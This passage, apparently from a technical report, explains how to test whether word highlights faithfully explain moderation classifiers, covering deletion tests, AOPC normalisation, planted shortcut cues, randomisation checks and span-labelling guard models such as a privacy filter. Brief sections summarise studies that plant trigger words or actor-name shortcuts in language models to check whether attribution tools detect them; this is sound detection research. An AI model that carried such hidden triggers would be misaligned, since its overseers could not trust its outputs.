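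AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the top *i* tokens) ]

With the two insults as the only features, this is (0.05 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.45.

Deletion curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That is right if the score stays near 1 and then drops sharply, but a score that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of the pixels would give the same area.

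### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these tests is that a text with words deleted or masked is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The score for "You ____, you ____." may be low because the insults are gone, or because the classifier handles gaps badly.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example of the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then masks each word to measure its importance. Every masked input is the same lone mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data. The model's score for that symbol is used to calculate every importance score, but it depends largely on the random starting values for training and the developer's settings.

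Hase and colleagues reject the usual wording of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the gap or the lost information caused the drop. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained classifier, because replacing the words changed the score. The problem is that people take the drop to show what the classifier learned to treat as evidence. That interpretation is wrong if a classifier trained on the same data from a different random start would have reacted differently to the gap.

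Users send a moderation classifier whole messages, so its behaviour on text with parts deleted or masked matters only as a proxy for its behaviour on real text.

### Retraining and replacing

Hooker and colleagues proposed making gaps familiar to the classifier by removing the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, then retraining and measuring how much accuracy falls. Hase and colleagues point out that this method evaluates large sets of highlights at once. It also tests a new classifier instead of the one that flagged the text, and a classifier retrained without "idiot" would probably rely more on "moron".

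Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the classifier for missing text during training. They add a second copy of each training text with the same label, keeping only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. When they later removed random tokens, classifiers trained this way kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy than ordinary ones.

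Comprehensiveness then fell, often by a lot. For highlights from LIME, it fell from 52 to 36 points on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and from 34 to 22 on fact-checking. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar gaps had inflated the scores. That is probably part of the explanation, but the extra training also rewards a classifier for predicting the label from the remaining text. If it learns to use redundant evidence, its comprehensiveness will be lower for that reason too.

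The other common approach is to replace the removed text with something plausible. Shilpika and colleagues use a recent version, computing a score by averaging over possible tokens. Hase and colleagues compared an earlier version with four simpler ways of removing a token: replacing it with a mask symbol, setting its embedding to zeros, deleting it, and making the network's attention skip it. They removed random tokens from texts in two datasets and treated the classifier's accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text was to it.

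The mask symbol and the skipped attention did best. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol, and plausible replacements were regularly more than 10 points below the best method. The last result is surprising, since fluent text should be the most familiar to the classifier. Accuracy probably falls because a language model filling in half a sentence also adds new evidence, which changes the meaning. Fluent replacements avoid the damage from gaps, but the test then compares the original text with whatever replaced it.

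An outside auditor can't retrain a vendor's classifier, but can replace the highlighted words with blanks ("You ____, you ____.") and then with neutral words ("You two, you lot."). If both versions remove the flag, it is much less likely that the flag disappeared because the blanks disrupted the sentence.

### Random deletion as a control

A safeguard that takes less work is to delete the same amount of text at random and compare the drops in score. Suppose masking either "you" in the toy message has no effect. There are six ways to mask two of the four words, and the average drop over all six is 0.175, against 0.85 for masking the two insults. If masking the two "you"s had also cut the score by 0.80, the drop of 0.85 would be very weak evidence that the score depends on the insults in particular.

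Results from DeYoung and colleagues show why the control matters. On pairs of sentences averaging 16 tokens in total, they measured these AOPC values for the same classifier:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.180 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 |
| Random scores | 0.081 |

Attention weights scored 0.105, but random deletion (last row) did about three quarters as much damage, so the score is weaker evidence for attention weights than it appears on its own. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.129 and random deletion scored 0.058, less than half as much. The baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each dataset.

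To make the control stricter, the random highlights should also match the real one in number of spans, span length and type of word. Words picked at random are mostly words like "the" and "of", so a real highlight may beat them only because it contains more nouns.

### Comparing one classifier with another

Even a perfect ranking gets a different AOPC on different classifiers. Take the toy classifier and the other one from earlier, which gives 0.95 to the full message but only 0.15 when one insult is missing. Count all four words as features, and assume again that "you" has no effect. The best possible order removes the insults first:

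| | Toy classifier | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| AOPC if one "you" comes first, then the insults | 0.44 | 0.63 |

A flawed ranking on the other classifier gets 0.63, almost as much as a perfect ranking on the toy classifier.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found gaps like this in trained networks. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect on the first and poor on the second. They counted eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale each score between its limits:

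normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The flawed ranking above then gets 0.5 on both classifiers, and a perfect one gets 1.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removing the tokens, which is impractical beyond about a dozen tokens. Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the best few candidates. With five candidates, a 30-token comment takes roughly 4,500 runs of the classifier. Five candidates were enough for most of their datasets, but one set of news articles needed 1,000.

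Across twelve models and eight attribution methods, normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods within a model. An auditor can therefore usually skip it when comparing two highlighting tools on a single classifier, but not when comparing two vendors' classifiers. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) had earlier proposed rescaling by the result for a completely blanked text, which needs only one extra run but doesn't find the best and worst orders. Neither approach solves the problem of unfamiliar gaps, because the limits also come from masked text.

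### How much text is left

Soft masking is another attempt to reduce the damage. It removes tokens at random, with probabilities based on their attribution scores, instead of cutting every token above a threshold. A token that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and an 80% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness test. Both tests measure how far a language model's next-token probabilities shift, relative to the shift when every input is zero.

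Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed a confound in this design. The expected number of tokens left is simply the sum of the scores, so a method that hands out high scores keeps more of the text and gets a better sufficiency result, whether or not it ranks the words well. They measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

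| Method | Words kept on average | Original soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Higher values are better in this test. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, evidently because they left so much of the review intact.

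Huang and Chan's correction raises each score *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average over the *m* tokens equals a target π:

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method gives the four words of the toy message scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.25, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.81. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2.8 words on average and the second 2.1. With π set to 0.53, the correction squares the first set of scores and leaves the second unchanged, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

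One study compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. On the film reviews, random scores dropped from second place to last in sufficiency. Attention weights and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom of the original ranking to the top two places on both models.

The new ranking is more believable, but it doesn't settle which method is best. No method consistently had the best sufficiency scores. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but Huang and Chan had used the same measures to choose how many network layers it combines for each dataset and model, an advantage the other methods didn't have. Random scores beat three of the eight methods on average comprehensiveness on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the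 text was involved, and Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

The correction also doesn't resolve the original objection. Huang and Chan's formula either keeps each token's embedding whole or sets it to zero, and zero embeddings were among the more disruptive replacements in the tests by Hase and colleagues.

### A case from dementia detection

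Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied deletion and insertion to classifiers that look for signs of dementia in speech transcripts. They trained three versions of BERT. The most accurate, at 83%, fills in a blank in a sentence about the patient's diagnosis. The other two use an ordinary classification layer, one with that sentence added to the transcript and one without, and both reached 81%.

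The researchers used integrated gradients to find the words that pushed each model towards "dementia", then masked or restored the top-ranked ones. Positive numbers mean that the words behaved like evidence for dementia:

| Model | Deletion, top 20% | Insertion, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 0.006 | −0.035 |
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary, with added sentence | 0.043 | 0.079 |

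Masking the highlighted words had little effect on the most accurate model's prediction, and restoring them made it slightly less likely to give the diagnosis. The highlights would have worried a clinician even without this test, because they included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture the patients were describing, and fillers such as "well".

These are raw scores from different models, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, but a negative score is a bad result on any scale. It may be negative because integrated gradients chose the wrong words, or because this model draws its evidence from combinations of words that no list of single words can capture. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also warn that their largest cuts, which masked half of the selected ranking, may partly measure the model's reaction to unfamiliar text.

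The published definitions also leave the insertion test's starting text unclear. Under their literal wording, insertion masks the selected words and then restores them, which would give exactly the same number as deletion. The figures differ, so the insertion test presumably started from a more heavily masked text. Anyone repeating a test like this needs to know exactly what text to start from.

### When masking judges masking

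Many attribution methods score words by masking them, which is also how a deletion test evaluates those scores. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that in some cases this overlap guarantees one method the top score. For example, if the test removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the label flips, no other method can beat leave-one-out, because the test repeats the calculation leave-one-out uses to rank words.

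A deletion test can also favor attribution methods that work in a similar way to the test, which is harder to notice. *RISE* proposed the deletion curve alongside a new attribution method and reported that the method did best on it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this method in effect scores each pixel by averaging the classifier's score over random masks that leave that pixel visible. Huang and Chan likewise note that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on deletion tests that measure changes in probability.

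Zhou and Shah take the idea to its conclusion. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, a program can search directly for the ranking that maximises them. They did this for a RoBERTa model on sentences from film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
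| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Leave-one-out is no longer guaranteed to win here because this test removes words cumulatively. LIME masks many words at once, as the test does, which may account for some of its lead. Hase and colleagues found that trying random highlights and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when each method was given about 1,000 runs.

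Zhou and Shah see this as a reason to use direct search, and they found little sign that it exploits quirks of the model. They are right for the narrow question of which words a user should remove to lift a flag, because removing words and checking the result measures this directly. But it is circular to present a good deletion score as *independent* evidence that a masking method has found what the classifier relies on. Testing with a different replacement from the one the method used makes the evidence somewhat more independent.

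*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes diagnosticity, a way to evaluate faithfulness tests themselves. Diagnosticity is the probability that a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Measuring it requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, and an ordinary classifier doesn't come with such pairs.

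### What an auditor can say after a passed test

If the two insults pass every check, the auditor can write that, in this version of the classifier, masking characters 4 to 9 and 15 to 20 lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.10 and removed the flag, while masking the same number of other words at random lowered the score much less. If replacing the insults with fluent text had the same effect, the auditor can add that the result doesn't depend on gaps in the text. This is a useful answer to most complaints about a single flag.

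Words other than the insults may also have mattered, and the low sufficiency of "idiot" alone shows that not every insult was necessary. Finding out whether the classifier treats "idiot" the same way in other messages takes a test on many messages, comparing the share of flags lifted by deleting the word with the share lifted by random deletions.

A report of the test should state whether the flag changed, as well as how far the score fell. Masking a highlight might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60. That is a large drop by the standards of most published results, but with a threshold of 0.5 the user's message would still be hidden. A drop near zero can mean that the highlight is wrong or that another part of the message has the same meaning.

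A good average score from a vendor is weaker evidence than a test the auditor runs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise sharply while a classifier's predictions and highlights on ordinary text stay the same.

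## Testing highlights on classifiers whose reasons are known in advance

A deletion test on an ordinary classifier gives researchers no known correct highlights to compare with the results. To get them, researchers can build a classifier whose reasons they already know, run a highlighting method on it and check whether the method marks the right words. They can write the classifier's weights by hand, plant a cue in its training data, or scramble its weights so that it has no learned reasons.

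### Classifiers with readable weights

The simplest transparent classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word. If "idiot" has a weight of 3, "moron" 2 and every other word 0, the weights alone show that a method is wrong if it highlights "you".

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, went a step further and built small neural networks by hand, each of which applies one known rule to ten or twenty input numbers. They measured the mean squared error between each method's scores and the correct ones, so lower is better:

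| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |

Every method worked on the weighted sum. In the network with cancelling features, one input can switch off another's effect, as "not" might in "not an idiot". The gradient inside the network is then zero, so gradient methods score both inputs zero and the explanation omits the conflict. Integrated gradients did better on a network trained to follow the same rule (0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons.

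When features interact, the correct importance scores depend on how importance is defined. Lee and colleagues worked out the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. For the toy message "You idiot, you moron.", every score is known, but 0.05 and 0.425 are each correct under a different definition of importance. A method can therefore lose points for using a different definition from the one used to work out the correct scores.

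Transparent models are most useful where all definitions agree, as they do for an input that can't affect the result. One of the networks has inputs that raise the score of every category equally and so never change the prediction. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, should give them scores of zero. The version in Captum, a popular software library, gave them large scores because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this cut the error from 62.9 to 0. Such a bug would be very hard to notice in a real moderation classifier.

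### Cues planted in the training data

Hand-built networks are far simpler than the classifiers that services use. Researchers can instead plant a cue in real text and train a classifier on it, so that one of the classifier's reasons is known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* with two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They copied randomly chosen examples, inserted special tokens that never occurred in the original data, and set each copy's label according to those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

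The researchers tried three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one special token anywhere in the text meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the "token in context" cue, the same tokens decided the label only if a third special token was also present. In the "ordered pair" cue, both tokens appeared and whichever came first decided the label. The researchers also scattered single tokens from the two-token cues through ordinary examples, so that one token alone did not predict the label. Real classifiers learn similar cues. For example, some trained on film reviews rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone is not evidence of a bad review.

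To verify that the classifiers used the cue, the researchers tested them on new texts that all contained it, with labels that followed it. Classifiers trained with the cue got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so the rest of the text could not have supplied the answers. Training with the cue hardly changed accuracy on ordinary texts.

The main measure was precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue. The researchers counted one top token for the single-token cue and two for the others. These are the results on the toxicity data for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence:

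| Method | Classifier | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
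| LIME | BERT | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient length is the overall size of a token's gradient, ignoring its sign. The integrated gradients rows use the baseline that worked better for each classifier, which was mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

The ranking depends heavily on the classifier. Gradient length was almost perfect on BERT and poor on the LSTM, while gradient times input did much better on the LSTM. The type of cue also mattered. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token cues in all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue in long film reviews. A good result on one classifier and one simple cue is therefore weak evidence about any other combination.

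Small settings made as much difference as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision on the single-token toxicity cue from 0.99 to 0.41. Computing integrated gradients from the probability instead of the log-odds lowered it from 0.69 to 0.27. A vendor that says only that it uses integrated gradients has therefore left out settings that can determine whether the highlight is right.

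Precision can also obscure a method's failure to find all the relevant tokens. LIME's precision of 0.59 for the token in context on BERT suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens. To find both, a reader would have had to go 77 tokens down LIME's ranking on average, compared with two for gradient length.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple token cues in BERT. That is reasonable for debugging, but each of their results comes from a single training run, and gradient length doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a flag. In "You idiot, just kidding", it might highlight the insult and the retraction in the same colour. LIME also did much better than gradients in deletion tests by DeYoung and colleagues, though on different data.

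### Making the cue the only route to the label

A planted cue is a poor answer key if the classifier can reach the label without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by spoiling the original labels. They keep each label with probability *r*, flip it otherwise, and then plant a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, a classifier for two categories can expect an accuracy of at most

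max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a classifier that scores 97% must owe its success to the cue.

In one experiment, beer reviews were given random labels, then every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with attention learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, or 10.3% on average over eleven training runs. Attention highlights would therefore have fallen mostly on other words, such as "hops" and "foam", although only the articles could predict the labels.

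Zhou and colleagues also tested two-part models of the kind Lei and colleagues designed, which classify a text from selected words alone. This time only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were random. The models selected almost only articles, but they sometimes chose random ones and missed informative ones. In such a model, words outside the highlight can't affect the final classification, but some words inside it may not affect it either.

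Evidence that is missing from the input is even harder to highlight. In experiments with images, Zhou and colleagues found that methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found the same imbalance in a sentiment classifier based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The study used pairs of texts that differed by a known edit and scored features inside the network rather than words. Accuracy at locating the sentiment was 0.792 when it had been inserted and 0.520 when it had been deleted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

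### Planted cues in language models

Bastings and colleagues used many special tokens, which are conspicuous. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in film reviews, a setup closer to the forum classifier that learned a negative association with grimlock77. They trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews, 0.3% of which contained a planted name. Putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier misclassified every review whose planted name contradicted its sentiment.

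The researchers then checked whether a planted name received higher scores than a random name in the same place. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their method traces the output of individual attention heads back to the input and needs one run of the model, while their version of LIME needed 3,000. These results are encouraging because the cue was rare and looked natural. But the researchers knew which words to compare, and it is harder to find a suspicious name among all the other words in a review.

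Lee and colleagues planted a trigger word in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that they trained to give one fixed response whenever the word appeared. They made two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably, and measured how much of the total attribution fell on the trigger word:

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
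| Shapley values, sampled | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The order of the methods is the same in both columns, but the left column is hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the trigger, or the model may not have relied on it consistently enough for it to be the correct answer. Bastings and colleagues avoided this doubt by requiring near-perfect accuracy from the model before scoring any method.

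Leave-one-out did so well partly because there was only one trigger. *TracLLM* (2025) gave language models long inputs with several planted passages, any of which could produce the same output. Leave-one-out became less effective, as it does with the two insults in the toy message, and scoring each passage by itself worked better.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned reason for its output. If a method gives the same highlight before and after randomising the weights, the highlight can't depend on what the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test for image classifiers. They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the highlights at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it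 could only memorise, and compared its highlights with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, produced nearly the same picture however many layers were scrambled. It was mostly tracing the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. Plain gradients passed the test. Integrated gradients produced pictures that still looked similar after scrambling, but the signs of the scores no longer matched, so a viewer who saw only the strength of the colours could easily have missed the change.

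The equivalent for text is a tool that colours words from a fixed list of insults. It would highlight "idiot" both before and after the classifier was scrambled, so it would fail the test. But most attribution methods for text seem to pass easily. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, scrambled a BERT sentiment classifier and found that the typical similarity between old and new integrated gradients scores fell to about zero. They think text differs from images because a token's score adds up hundreds of embedding numbers, so any pattern carried over from the input mostly cancels out.

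Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A tool that highlights words at random also passes, because its highlights before and after scrambling never match. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for a common measure of image similarity, and concludes that the test can't be used to rank methods. It also explains that a faithful method's highlights may change only a little. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful method should give that part a low score both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task.

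Researchers still use the test, with some corrections. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied it to image classifiers but left out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues had criticised. Scrambled networks have also become a control for newer kinds of explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used a language model to describe features found inside other language models, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where those features were active. Trained and scrambled models got similar scores, so a high score alone doesn't establish that a description captures anything the model learned.

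### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in all the planted-cue tests above knew what to look for, but someone examining a real classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained some classifiers to rely on a planted hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three.

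When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, integrated gradients highlighted it, with a similarity to a perfect highlight of 0.67 (1 means identical). But the similarity was still 0.46 for a classifier that ignored the tag. A conspicuous object can be highlighted whether or not the classifier uses it, so a highlight on the tag is only moderate evidence of a fault. No method reliably revealed the blur.

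X-rays without the tag posed a different problem, because a highlight can't mark a missing tag. Likewise, a developer who reviewed flags on posts from other accounts would never see "grimlock77" highlighted, however faithful the tool. In a study with 200 participants, gradient highlights didn't lead people to clearly reject the faulty classifiers, even when the researchers had told them which cues might be present. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods can reveal unknown cues. Both studies are about images, and a cue such as blur has no obvious counterpart in text. The closest might be a writing style or dialect, which is spread over a whole message, so a few highlighted words would represent it badly.

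### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues suit highlights unusually well because Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of tokens, as highlights are. Even so, a highlight can score perfectly and still leave out the reason for the decision. When the order of two planted tokens determines the label, the correct highlight marks the same two tokens for both labels, so it doesn't show the reader that the order decided the outcome. Sarcasm, threats and manipulation often depend on how a whole sentence fits together, so there may be no short list of correct words to plant for them.

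Success on planted cues also doesn't limit the error rate on natural ones. A method that finds 99 of 100 planted tokens has a measured error of 1% on tokens of that kind, in that classifier. Natural cues differ in strength, overlap with other evidence and appear in contexts the experimenter didn't choose, so they aren't a sample from the same population. Failure on planted cues is better evidence of how a method will do on natural ones. If a tool misses a strong, simple cue in a classifier much like the one under audit, auditors have little reason to trust it with subtler cues.

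Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before examining the real classifier, developers train similar ones that must use known features and try the planned method on them. The forum's developers could retrain copies of their classifier with invented usernames, some attached to hundreds of abusive posts and some to only a few, and see which names the tool highlights. An outside auditor would want to choose the names and watch the training, since whoever trains a model can also make its explanations misleading. If the tool found even the names attached to only a few posts, the developers could be fairly confident in a result that highlighted no real usernames, but they still wouldn't know how often the tool misses a threat that contains no threatening word.

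## Guard models and detectors trained to output spans

When a classifier gives only a score, a post-hoc method has to infer which words led to it. Developers can avoid this step by training a model to output spans itself, using examples in which people or another language model have marked the relevant words. These spans take little computation and usually look sensible. Whether they explain the verdict depends on how the model connects spans to verdicts, which varies widely among recent models.

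### A label for every token

OpenAI Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, finds personal data by labeling each token and grouping the labeled tokens into spans. It doesn't classify the text as a whole. If a service flags a message whenever the model finds a span, the flag will always match the highlighted text.

In the model card, OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a span, continues it, ends it or is a complete span. One more label, for tokens outside any span, brings the total to 33 labels.

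The model began as a text generator small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI replaced the layer that predicted the next token with one that scores the 33 labels, then trained the model on labeled text. Each layer can use information from up to 128 tokens on either side of a given token.

Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce impossible sequences. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for a name:

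| Label | "Ben" | "Morgan" |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a name | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ends a name | 0 | 0.40 |
| Complete name | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Outside | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The most probable labels are "begins" and "outside", which describe a span that starts and never ends. Privacy Filter therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring permitted sequence. "Begins, ends" scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and "complete, outside" scores 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so Privacy Filter highlights "Ben Morgan". As it moves through the text, the algorithm keeps only the best sequence ending in each label, so it doesn't have to list every sequence.

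Users can adjust six biases that make the decoder more or less likely to start, continue or close a span. If a bias multiplied the score for closing a span by 0.8, the score for "begins, ends" would drop to 0.16 and the highlight would shrink to "Ben", even though the model's probabilities had not changed. A record of the highlight should therefore include these settings.

OpenAI reports these F1 scores:

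| Test data | Tokens | Exact spans |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, synthetic personal data | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| The same, with corrected labels | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| CredData, passwords and keys in code | 0.842 | 0.617 |
| The same, with corrected labels | 0.844 | 0.624 |

The gap between tokens and spans in CredData comes partly from boundaries that are slightly off. Even the model card's examples are inconsistent, with the final full stop of the address "12 3rd St." included in the span in one example and left out in another. The card also gives the address an end position of 31 in the text "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", which has only 30 characters. Python ignores the excess, so slicing the text at [20, 31) still returns the right string. Software that checks stored highlights should also check that no span runs past the end of the text.

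The corrected scores are somewhat inflated. To correct PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI asked a language model to review spans that Privacy Filter had marked and the dataset hadn't, and excluded about 10,000 of them as missing labels. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. But the review didn't cover personal data that both the dataset and Privacy Filter had missed, so this step could only raise the score.

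### Causes outside the span

A span from Privacy Filter marks the personal data, but other words may have led the model to recognise it. OpenAI tested this with short synthetic texts. In some, a clue came before the data, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In others, the clue came afterwards or was missing. The table gives the model's recall:

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
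|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.894 | 0.496 |
| Email address | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.863 | 0.705 |

Email addresses are recognisable by their format, but the model missed most phone numbers that had no clue in the surrounding words. In the landline example, the highlight covers only the digits, although the words before them may be why the model marked anything. This highlight suits a user who wants to know what to remove. A developer investigating why the model masked a harmless order number needs to find the clue, either by masking the surrounding words or by using an attribution method.

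Whether a span is correct also depends on the labeling policy. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured an exact-span F1 of 0.855 on one synthetic dataset but only 0.464 on medical questions and 0.453 on legal ones. On the medical questions, the model found 82% of the marked spans, but only 32% of the spans it output were correct under the dataset's labels. According to OpenAI's model card, this is partly because the medical and legal dataset marks only data about the person asking, so another person's name counts as a false alarm. After OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of that dataset, token F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962, so much of the original shortfall evidently came from differences in labeling rules and formats.

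People also disagree about such policies. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) marked 200 documents by hand, separating data that should always be redacted from data whose sensitivity depends on context. Their 85 participants agreed with 89.4% of the mandatory redactions but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on their measure of character coverage, and the best general language models, equipped with tools, averaged 0.71. OpenAI recommends testing Privacy Filter and training it further for medical, legal and financial text.

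The detector in *AEGIS* (2026) applies the same design to offensive language. It uses five token labels: the beginning and inside of a milder span, the beginning and inside of a harsher span, and everything else. A separate output predicts the target. This design works well for insults, but less well for threats or dangerous requests in which no single phrase breaks the rules.

### A verdict head and a word head

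Guard models usually judge the whole message. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, introduce LEG, which adds a highlight to that verdict. A shared transformer reads the prompt and produces a list of numbers, *h*ᵢ, for each token. Two small output layers, called heads, then use these lists:

verdict = softmax(W₁ Σ αᵢ*h*ᵢ + b₁)

label of token *i* = softmax(W₂*h*ᵢ + b₂)

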